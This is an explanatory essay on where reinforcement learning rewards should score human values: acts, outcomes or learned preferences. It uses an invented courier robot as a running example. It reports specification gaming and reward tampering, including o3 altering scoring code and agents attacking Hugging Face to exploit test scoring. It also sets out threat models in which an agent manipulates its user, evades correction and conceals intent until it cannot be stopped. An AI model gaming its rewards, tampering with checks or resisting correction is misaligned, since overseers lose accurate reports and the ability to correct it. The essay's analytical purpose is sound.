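# Rewarding actions, outcomes or learned preferences: where to place human values in reinforcement learning

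## What a reward function scores, and how it can be gamed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, for its actions, and over many attempts training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more frequent. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Traditionally an engineer writes the rule, and it alone determines which of the agent's decisions count as good.

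Anyone who wants the agent to respect a human value therefore has to build that value into the reward. For example, the designers of a delivery robot might want it to leave people's gardens alone. They could penalize the robot for driving into a flower bed, or they could penalize it for crushed flowers, however the damage happened. They could also show people recordings of the robot at work, ask which ones they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. This third option is a way to decide the scores, so it can be combined with either of the first two, which specify whether to score an act or an outcome.

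### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it with six parts. The first two are a set of actions and a set of states, each of which describes the world at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it still holds the parcel and whether the flowers are standing. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The other parts are a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. If an earlier event still matters, the designers have to record it in the state.

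A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may choose at random with set probabilities. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The same policy can produce different trajectories because the transitions, and often the policy's choice of actions, are random. The policy's value, J(π), is the average return over these trajectories, and training searches for policies with a high value. J(π) can also be calculated from the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the occupancy measure multiplied by the reward.

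*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) divides the model into an environment and an objective. The environment consists of the states, actions, transitions and starting distribution, and it determines what can happen. The objective consists of the reward function and discount factor, and it ranks the policies. A designer can change the objective without changing the garden, and the garden can also change on its own.

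### What the function takes as input

The simplest reward, R(s), depends only on the state. In the garden example, the designers could subtract 8 points in the state where the robot hands over the parcel and the flowers lie crushed. They have to limit the penalty to that one moment, because penalizing every state with crushed flowers would subtract points again at each later step for the same damage.

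R(s, a) also depends on the action. It can subtract 8 for the action "enter the bed", whether or not any stems break. R(s, a, s′) also depends on the next state s′, so it can apply the penalty only when a step crushes standing flowers, whichever action caused it. Skalse and colleagues treat this as the most general form, then simplify it by averaging over the possible next states, which lets them work with R(s, a) alone in a fixed environment.

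All of these are Markov rewards, because they depend only on the latest step. A designer could instead give one score to a whole trajectory. A rule like "cross the lawn at most once a day" is naturally scored over the whole day's run, though a Markov reward can express it if the designers add a count of crossings to the state. Subramani and colleagues observe that arbitrary functions of trajectories capture many intuitive objectives but are generally intractable to optimise. Markov rewards are far easier to train on, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them.

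An action-level reward scores the act an agent chooses in a situation, regardless of its consequences, while an outcome-level reward scores the resulting state of the world, however the agent reached it.

### Where the scores come from

A designer can write any of these functions by hand or fit it to human judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to fit one. People watch two short segments of behaviour and choose the better one. The designer then uses a statistical model of such choices, usually the Bradley–Terry model, to fit a reward function to many of them, so that the preferred segments tend to have the higher return. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the fitted function.

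The fitted function still needs an input. Kaufmann and colleagues list human feedback on whole episodes, on segments and on single steps. Their survey includes one system in which people marked individual actions as good or bad, and another in which they marked only whether the outcome was a success. People provide the scores in both systems, but what they score differs as much as it would between two formulas written by an engineer.

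In the common method for learning a reward from preferences, people compare segments many steps long, but the fitted function assigns a number to each state and action, and a segment's score is the sum of those numbers. Subramani and colleagues point out that many learned reward models share this structure, so the people who build them have assumed, often without saying so, that a Markov reward can express what people want. Even when the reward is learned from people's preferences, whoever designs the reward model still has to decide whether to reward acts or outcomes.

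### True reward, proxy reward and specification gaming

Scores from either source may be wrong. The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the imperfect stand-in they use to train the agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says that a proxy can be a hand-made formula that approximates a complex goal, or a function inferred from human feedback, which can be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. Designers sometimes use a proxy even when they could write down the real measure of success. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that this measure is often sparse, say 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so an agent that almost never succeeds by accident has almost nothing to learn from. Experts therefore replace the measure with a denser reward, which they typically find by trial and error.

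Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective, for example by scoring well on the proxy, without achieving the outcome the designers intended (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). Many papers call it reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that term only for exploiting flawed rewards during training. It separately studies how trained models exploit flaws in the tasks users give them.

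In the best-known case, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. They assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance (OpenAI, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was still about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

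Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards for progress towards the goal. But their other cases show that rewarding only results, or relying on human feedback, does not reliably prevent gaming. In a block-stacking task, the designers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. In a grasping task rewarded through human feedback, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the evaluators to be holding the object.

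Skalse and colleagues formally define a proxy reward function as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy value while lowering the true value. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms (1 point to 0), while the true scores are 1 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is not hackable, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

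Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that randomise, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The theorem has limited practical force because it shows only that some change of policy would score higher on one function and lower on the other, not that training will find it.

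But training often does find one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the problem as routine and advises engineers to log the real task metrics separately from the training reward. The problem persists even when the agent can describe what its designers meant. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts the boat, which had no notion of a race, with o3, an OpenAI language model that tampered with the scoring code in programming tasks. After o3 produced one such plan, METR, which evaluates AI models, asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The scores in METR's tests were not training rewards, so METR reads the cheating as a habit that earlier training had rewarded. More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested models on 25 of its own scenarios and measured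 rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as reported in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

### A courier and a flower bed

An invented example shows how flawed rewards differ. A courier robot has to bring a parcel to a door. Under the designers' true reward, it earns 10 for the delivery, loses 1 for every step, and loses 8 if it crushes the flowers. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum. The road takes 4 steps and returns 10 − 4 = 6. The shortcut through the flower bed takes 2 steps and returns 10 − 2 − 8 = 0. An agent trained on the true reward would learn to take the road.

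The designers can't program the true reward into the robot, because its software has no direct access to the condition of the flowers. Suppose they install a garden camera and subtract 8 when the image shows damage. This is an outcome-level reward, but it depends on the camera image. The robot can now spend one step covering the camera and two driving through the flower bed. It scores 10 − 3 = 7, more than it would by taking the road, though the true return is 7 − 8 = −1.

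Suppose instead that they use an action-level reward that subtracts 8 whenever the robot enters the bed. They don't penalize entering the strip along the garden wall, where flowers also grow. A route through the strip takes 3 steps and crushes the flowers but avoids the penalized action, so it too scores 7, although its true return is −1.

| Route | Steps | True return | Score with camera penalty | Score with penalty on "enter the bed" |
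|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Straight through the bed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover camera, then bed | 3 | −1 | 7 | −1 |
| Along the wall | 3 | −1 | −1 | 7 |

Both proxies are hackable in the formal sense, since each ranks one harmful route above the road. Both agree exactly with the true reward on the two routes the designers had in mind, the road and the direct way through the bed, so tests on those routes would have found nothing wrong. Each proxy also penalises the trick that defeats the other (assuming the camera's view includes the wall), which suggests using both penalties together. This only just helps, because a robot that covers the camera and then follows the wall needs 4 steps and scores 6, the same as the road, although its true return is −2.

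Whether the agent exploits the flaw in the camera reward also depends on the map. If covering the camera took three steps instead of one, the trick would score 5 and taking the road would score higher. The reward would then look sound until someone moved the camera somewhere easier to reach.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the covered camera example. A simulated robot moved about a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It could vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or put a rug over it. The true reward counted deliveries to the bin, while the proxy used a cheap sensor that counted every cell with no visible dirt, including those covered by a rug. After 500 training episodes on the proxy (with some shaping to speed up learning), the robot used the rug twice, delivered nothing,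 and finished with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. Most of those 23 points came from cells that were clean at the start, so the score somewhat overstates what the robot gained by hiding dirt, and Osei trained it on only one layout. Still, the robot learned to hide dirt without being directed to, because using the rug takes one action and delivering dirt to the bin takes several.

Using human judges would not necessarily solve the problem for the courier's designers. Someone who compares runs using the garden camera's footage, and assumes a dark picture means the garden is undamaged, will prefer the 3-step run with the covered camera to the 4-step run by road. A reward function that accurately fits this person's choices will then also score the two runs in the wrong order.

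## The case for rewarding actions

The practical argument for action-level rewards is that people can score an act knowing only what the agent is doing and in what situation. Scoring an outcome requires them to predict or measure it first, and the agent may be able to interfere with the measurement. For example, a supervisor who sees a robot reach up to cover the garden camera can object immediately, without knowing what will happen to the flowers.

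The other argument is that some values concern acts rather than outcomes. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie or break a promise usually objects to the act, even when it does no harm. Philosophers call a moral theory deontological if it judges acts by whether they conform to rules, and consequentialist if it judges them purely by their consequences. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that designers who teach morality by putting numbers on outcomes commit themselves to consequentialism, although philosophers dispute whether consequentialist terms can express every ethical theory. A designer who believes lying is wrong in itself can state that value directly by scoring the act. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, add that clear rules make it easy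 for regulators to oversee an AI system and impose penalties.

### Penalties, constraints, approval and ethics scores

The simplest form of action-based reward is a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, like the courier's penalty for entering the flower bed. Tennant and colleagues discuss agents trained with extra rewards based on deontology and other moral theories. A fixed penalty deters the agent only when it is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. If the penalty for lying is 8 points, the agent still has a reason to lie for a gain of 10.

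Designers who increase the penalty for one wrong also change how it compares with other wrongs. Dargasz gives the example of a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge while one person is drowning in the river and another is standing on the bridge in its way. If the designers assign numbers to rescuing people and to pushing them into the water, the robot's choice depends on those numbers and on the probabilities, and the designers do not directly control it.

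A hard constraint removes the forbidden action from the agent's options, so the agent can't take it, however large the gain. Neufeld and colleagues, whose work Dargasz describes, built a "normative supervisor", a program that checks actions against rules written in a formal logic of obligation and permission and filters out the forbidden ones. Designers can also rank the rules, for example by putting the duty to rescue above the duty not to push. A constraint isn't itself a reward, so the agent still needs an ordinary reward to learn which of the remaining actions to take.

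Designers who don't want to write rules can ask a person to rate the agent's actions one at a time, a method called approval. Or they can train a program to recognise wrongdoing and combine its score for each action with the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is. With the second method, the agent may still do something bad if it estimates that the action is useful enough.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

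In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building advanced AI systems around human approval. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's later post *Abstract approval-direction* contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, whose designers write down a utility function and build the agent to maximise it.

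Christiano wanted Hugh to rate one action above another if he expected it to turn out better. The rating depends on Hugh's forecast, not on what actually happens, so Arthur gains nothing from a clever plan whose merits Hugh can't see. If Arthur played chess, he would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. MONA, a more recent training method, also relies on this separation between forecasts and actual outcomes.

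Christiano accepted this loss for several reasons. An overseer who had to evaluate outcomes for a very capable agent might in principle need to evaluate the entire future, while an overseer of actions can start with simple agents and become more capable along with them. Christiano also worried about irreversible mistakes. An agent with the wrong goal generally tries to keep it, whereas Arthur will accept a change to his design if Hugh approves of it. Finally, Christiano expected errors to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does slack work but doesn't work against Hugh.

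Approval-direction also removes a motive for manipulation. An agent that maximises its total approval over time has a reason to influence the person giving approval. In one of Christiano's sketches, an agent called Arthur considers only the predicted rating of his current action, so he doesn't try to change later ratings.

The scheme depends on Hugh's ratings reflecting how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for a detour, so he drives across. If Hugh would instead rate the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, Arthur takes the detour.

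### What TAMER and COACH found about human trainers

Researchers had already trained agents on people's approval of individual actions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and presses one key to praise it and another to criticise it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone reasoned that the agent doesn't need to do this with an attentive trainer, who can consider an action's long-term effects before praising it. TAMER therefore treats the feedback as a label on the last action or last few actions. It fits a function that predicts the label for any state and action, then picks the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future feedback.

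Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best competing methods learned nothing in their first hundred games, but after thousands of games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. The trainers quickly passed on what they knew, but most had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further.

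Knox and Stone later showed, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that an agent that adds up future approval can fail at its task. Of 46 trainers whose records they examined, 45 had given more praise than criticism. Without discounting, an agent can gain more from such feedback by repeating a loop of mildly praised actions than by finishing the task, since finishing ends the praise. They took reward functions fitted to the feedback of 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. With no discounting, all 19 functions produced the worst possible performance. The five agents they watched were all going round in circuits, much as the CoastRunners boat did. The trainers had originally taught agents that considered only immediate approval, so they might have given different feedback to agents that looked ahead.

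In 2009 Knox and Stone also suspected, without testing it, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's feedback on the same action depended on how the agent had behaved before. They asked people online to train a virtual dog, whose behaviour was scripted, to reach a goal quickly without walking through green cells. In the first two rounds a "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog took a long way round, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe path. In the third round every dog went the long way round. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog gave the dog's first step in that round an average of +9.8, those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8.

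MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from s onwards. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. When the agent nearly always takes the worst action, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of about +5. When it nearly always takes the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. A trainer can therefore praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later, once the agent usually does better.

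The match with the dog experiment is loose. A dog that always takes the long way round does no better or worse than usual when it takes it again, so the action's advantage is zero. Yet people in that group gave clearly negative feedback.

The researchers built COACH, an algorithm that uses the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage that a standard algorithm would estimate from rewards. One of them used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay near a ball by pressing the praise button many times in quick succession. When the trainer then pressed it just once more, the robot drove off, because TAMER treated the weaker signal as a lower score for staying. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019)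 used the same substitution with feedback of only −1, 0 or 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a version of COACH converges if the feedback exactly equals the advantage.

These findings strengthen the case for rewarding actions in one respect. The advantage reflects everything that follows an action, so a trainer who can foresee the results can convey them in a single number per action. But feedback that changes with the agent's policy is a poor way to teach a fixed rule such as a ban on lying, because an agent that used to tell serious lies might earn praise for telling a small one.

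### Steering agents in the MACHIAVELLI games

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used software instead of human trainers to score each action. They worked with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games whose annotators labelled the available choices for deception, theft, killing and other wrongs. The researchers picked 10 of the games and trained a separate agent to score points in each. Using other games, they also trained classifiers, each of which estimates from the text of a scene and a choice whether the choice involves one kind of wrong. During play, they chose actions with the probabilities

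π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

P_RL is higher for actions that the trained agent predicts will earn points, and P_attribute is higher for actions that the classifier rates as free of the wrong in question. The weight α runs from 0, which uses only P_RL, to 1, which uses only P_attribute. Mujtaba and colleagues compared the results with an earlier design that subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated value during training whenever a classifier flags it as harmful. The table scales violations so that random play scores 100.

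| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Same agent, steered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 105.7 |

Steering with α = 0.5 reduced violations by 38 percent and points by 47 percent. When the classifiers had full control, agents scored no more points than random play and committed only slightly fewer violations in total, though steering against a particular type of violation reduced that type more (the figure for killing fell from 162 to 50). The penalty during training seems a much better trade-off. It kept 93 percent of the points and achieved most of the reduction in violations, perhaps because those agents could learn other ways to score.

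It's also unclear how much of the reduction came from the classifiers' ethical content. The researchers ran the method in reverse, steering the points-trained agents towards wrongdoing. At α = 0.2, total violations were 107.8 with steering towards wrongdoing and 106.0 with steering away from it, and the points were almost identical. Both totals are far below 162.1, so most of the drop at that setting probably came from mixing in a second set of probabilities, which made play more random. The classifiers clearly mattered at higher weights. At α = 0.8, deception was 71 when the researchers steered against it and 159 when they steered towards it.

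The classifiers detected about 90 percent of the violations, but most of what they flagged was not a violation. Mujtaba and colleagues consider this acceptable because it makes the agent cautious, although it also lowers the agent's score. They studied only the ten most frequent kinds of violation, which excluded broken promises, even though keeping promises is a standard example of a value that concerns actions.

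### Incomplete lists, missing context and fallible overseers

Critics of explicit rules point out that no list of bad acts is complete. Tennant and colleagues give the example of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot must not harm a human being. What counts as harm varies so much between environments that defining it for an open-ended robot remains a great challenge, and users have preferences they can't put into words. Gaps in the list matter more when an agent is searching for reward. The courier, for example, avoided the penalty on the flower bed by driving along the wall.

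Rules can also conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot endangers its human colleagues by standing still, because any movement would risk breaking one law or another. Designers can rank the rules to prevent this, but people disagree about the ranking.

Defenders can reply that action-level rewards don't require a list. Hugh can respond to situations nobody foresaw, and a classifier can generalise from examples. Dargasz keeps explicit rules but lets the agent learn them case by case. If her simulated robot ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the rule. This makes the list easier to extend, though someone still has to notice each omission.

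The description of an act may also leave out what makes it wrong. "Move forward" is harmless on an empty bridge but could be fatal if someone is standing there. Taking a bag is theft only if it belongs to somebody else, and a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it's false. Designers can deal with this by scoring the action together with the state, which is why the MACHIAVELLI classifiers take both the scene and the choice as input. But ownership and belief can also be hard to observe. Scoring acts therefore has the greatest practical advantage where the wrong is visible in the act and its immediate setting.

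Christiano acknowledged that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the less able of Arthur and his overseer, Hugh. Hugh may also approve of an action because he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find such actions. In response, Christiano proposed applying approval to Arthur's internal decisions too, so that Arthur wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings unless Hugh approved of looking. He also hoped that AI assistants could help overseers keep up with the agents they supervise, which would require that an agent have no important information its overseer lacks.

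Christiano argued that goal-directed designs face equally serious problems. This is plausible when the people who write the goal have the same blind spots as the people who would rate the actions. It is less convincing when anyone can check the result. For example, a chess program that learns from wins and losses can become far better than the person who would have rated its moves.

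## The case for rewarding outcomes

People mostly care about actions because of their consequences. The courier's designers penalised entering the flower bed because they wanted the flowers to survive, and a reward based on the flowers' condition expresses this aim directly. It also covers routes the designers never considered, such as the one along the garden wall, because it depends on damage to the flowers rather than on where the robot drove.

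Rewarding outcomes also leaves the agent free to find better ways to reach the goal. If the courier discovers a gate nobody told it about, a reward for the delivered parcel encourages it to use the gate, while a person rating each move might object to the unfamiliar turn. The evaluator only has to recognise a good result, which is often easier than knowing how to achieve one. Developers of language models rely on this difference when they reward correct final answers. Under certain conditions, a reward that depends only on the state may also remain valid when the environment changes and the agent needs a different route.

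### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that future agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues, which puts a ceiling on its performance. Silver and Sutton want to remove this ceiling, which Christiano accepted for his approval-directed agents.

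They propose grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent that designs materials from measurements of their strength. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report what happened to them. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can give a grounded judgement of it, while an expert who has only read the recipe is prejudging it.

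Silver and Sutton cite systems that went beyond what they could learn from people. AlphaZero discovered new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent trained on the expert opinions of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people got past such ideas only by testing them against the world.

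These successes are less informative about values. The rules of chess determine who has won and a proving system checks each proof, so the measurement is practically the same as the outcome. By contrast, a resting heart rate is not the same as health. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind did not move from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined.

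To bridge that gap, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combine the available signals into one number. For the request "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. They call this bi-level optimisation, because the system optimises user feedback at the top level and grounded signals below it. They argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, if an agent rewarded for making paperclips began to cause concern, the reward would change before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long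 periods.

### Byrnes's reply

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that agents trained on experience could become extremely capable, but denies that this plan would make them safe. He argues that the agent in the fitness example could maximise its reward by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise without end and preventing anyone from switching it off. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results five years later could bribe or threaten the examiner.

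In the paint shaker example, the measurement is wrong because the tracker records steps that nobody took, and better sensors would help. They wouldn't help with the forced exercise, where the user really takes the steps but the reward omits the user's freedom.

Byrnes doesn't think user feedback solves either problem. He admits he is unsure how to read the plan, but he thinks it uses feedback to choose among many possible combinations of signals. If an agent would behave dangerously when maximising every one of those combinations, choosing among them more cleverly doesn't help. If the feedback itself is the reward, the agent can get more reward by coercing or manipulating the person who gives it.

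He accepts that developers can currently train an agent, see what goes wrong and change the reward, and he expects this to work for a while longer. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and avoid it, for example by behaving well until its developers can no longer stop it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this danger but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. The two sides disagree about whether people could still change the reward of such an agent, and neither has an experiment that settles this, because both are describing agents that plan far better than those of 2025.

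### Rewarding a measurement

The courier's camera penalty depends on an image of the garden, not on the garden itself. It is a reward on observations, R(o), and it matches a reward on the state, R(s), only while the observation reflects the state as the designers assumed.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses how an agent can gain by breaking this link. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. Exploiting the bug and covering the courier's camera both corrupt the information that the reward function receives. An agent can also tamper with the reward function itself, by altering the program that calculates the reward or by influencing the feedback people use to correct it. The robot that flipped a brick over did not tamper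 with its reward function or the information it received. That information was accurate, but the quantity being rewarded was badly chosen.

In this analysis, an agent has an incentive to tamper if it can tamper and would get more reward by doing so. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of which variables affect which, then look for a chain of causes that runs from the agent's actions, through the reward function or its input, to the reward. Without such a chain, even a very capable agent gains nothing by tampering, but the presence of a chain doesn't guarantee that tampering would increase its reward.

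The running example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on certain squares to change how much rocks and diamonds are worth. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent makes both worth +1 and collects both.

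One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its present reward function. Let θₜ stand for the reward function's settings at time t. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over future steps, so it can gain by changing the later settings. Under the remedy, it maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ) instead. But if the agent takes into account that new settings would change its own later actions, it has a reason to preserve the old ones. In the example, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Designers can prevent this by making the agent plan as if its present settings would govern all its later actions. It then leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on states and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. However, such an agent also won't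 protect its reward function from accidental damage.

Another remedy is to have the agent treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Corrupting the evidence would only mislead the agent about what it is trying to maximise, so its only reason to influence the user is to get more informative feedback. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate people for information. The designers also have to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

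Neither remedy stops an agent from covering a camera. Designers can instead make the reward depend on the full history of observations and actions, so that a run in which the courier covers the camera earns nothing, whatever the image shows. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists whenever some fixed policy reliably performs the task, because the reward could go to agents that follow that policy. Designers who already knew the policy could program it directly, so the result has little practical use on its own. This remedy also weakens the case for rewarding outcomes somewhat, because it relies on scoring the actions that led to the result.

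Alternatively, the reward can depend on the agent's estimate of the state. A courier that covers the camera and drives through the bed still has the information that it crushed the flowers. Doing so would score 10 − 3 − 8 = −1, so the courier would take the road instead and score 6. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's estimate correctly. The agent also needs a reason to keep track of the flowers. If it learns by predicting future observations, and none of them will reveal the flowers' condition, its estimate may not include that condition.

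Everitt and colleagues prove results about incentives under stated assumptions, and they leave open how to choose a good reward. They also wrote that the agents of the time mostly could not tamper seriously. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found the attack was part of the agents' effort to learn how to exploit the test's automated scoring.

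Action-level rewards depend on measurements too. Byrnes argues in a later post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), that if the reward depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world, a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught lying.

### Leaving out something people value

Even a perfectly measured reward can omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when such an omission does harm. In its model, a state s is a list of L attributes, such as delivery speed and the condition of a garden. True utility U rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. U and C are continuous, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one, and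 the robot raises this proxy as far as it can.

If the state settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because if one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy rewards. This needn't be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable.

The main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then for any level u, any such proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's minimum lies below it, optimising the proxy eventually drives true utility down to u or lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so this harm is guaranteed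 for every proxy only when the compactness condition holds.

In an invented example that satisfies the assumptions, x is delivery speed, y is the condition of the garden, and true utility is x + y. Resources limit x and y to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either uses twice as much of the resources as the one before. The robot starts at x = 2 and y = 4, and its proxy rewards only x.

| Speed x (the proxy) | Garden y | True utility x + y |
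|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| 4.32 | −10.00 | −5.68 |

True utility rises at first, so the proxy would appear to work in early tests. After that, the robot ruins the garden for ever smaller gains in speed. If the garden's condition can fall to −100, true utility ends near −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a recommender system. The system's proxy counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being.

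The theorem doesn't show how soon the decline begins. It assumes that the robot never stops optimising and that an omitted attribute can become very bad. The courier's flowers don't meet the second condition, because the loss from crushing them stops at 8 points. The result matters most for agents with wide powers, whose actions can affect things like health or freedom.

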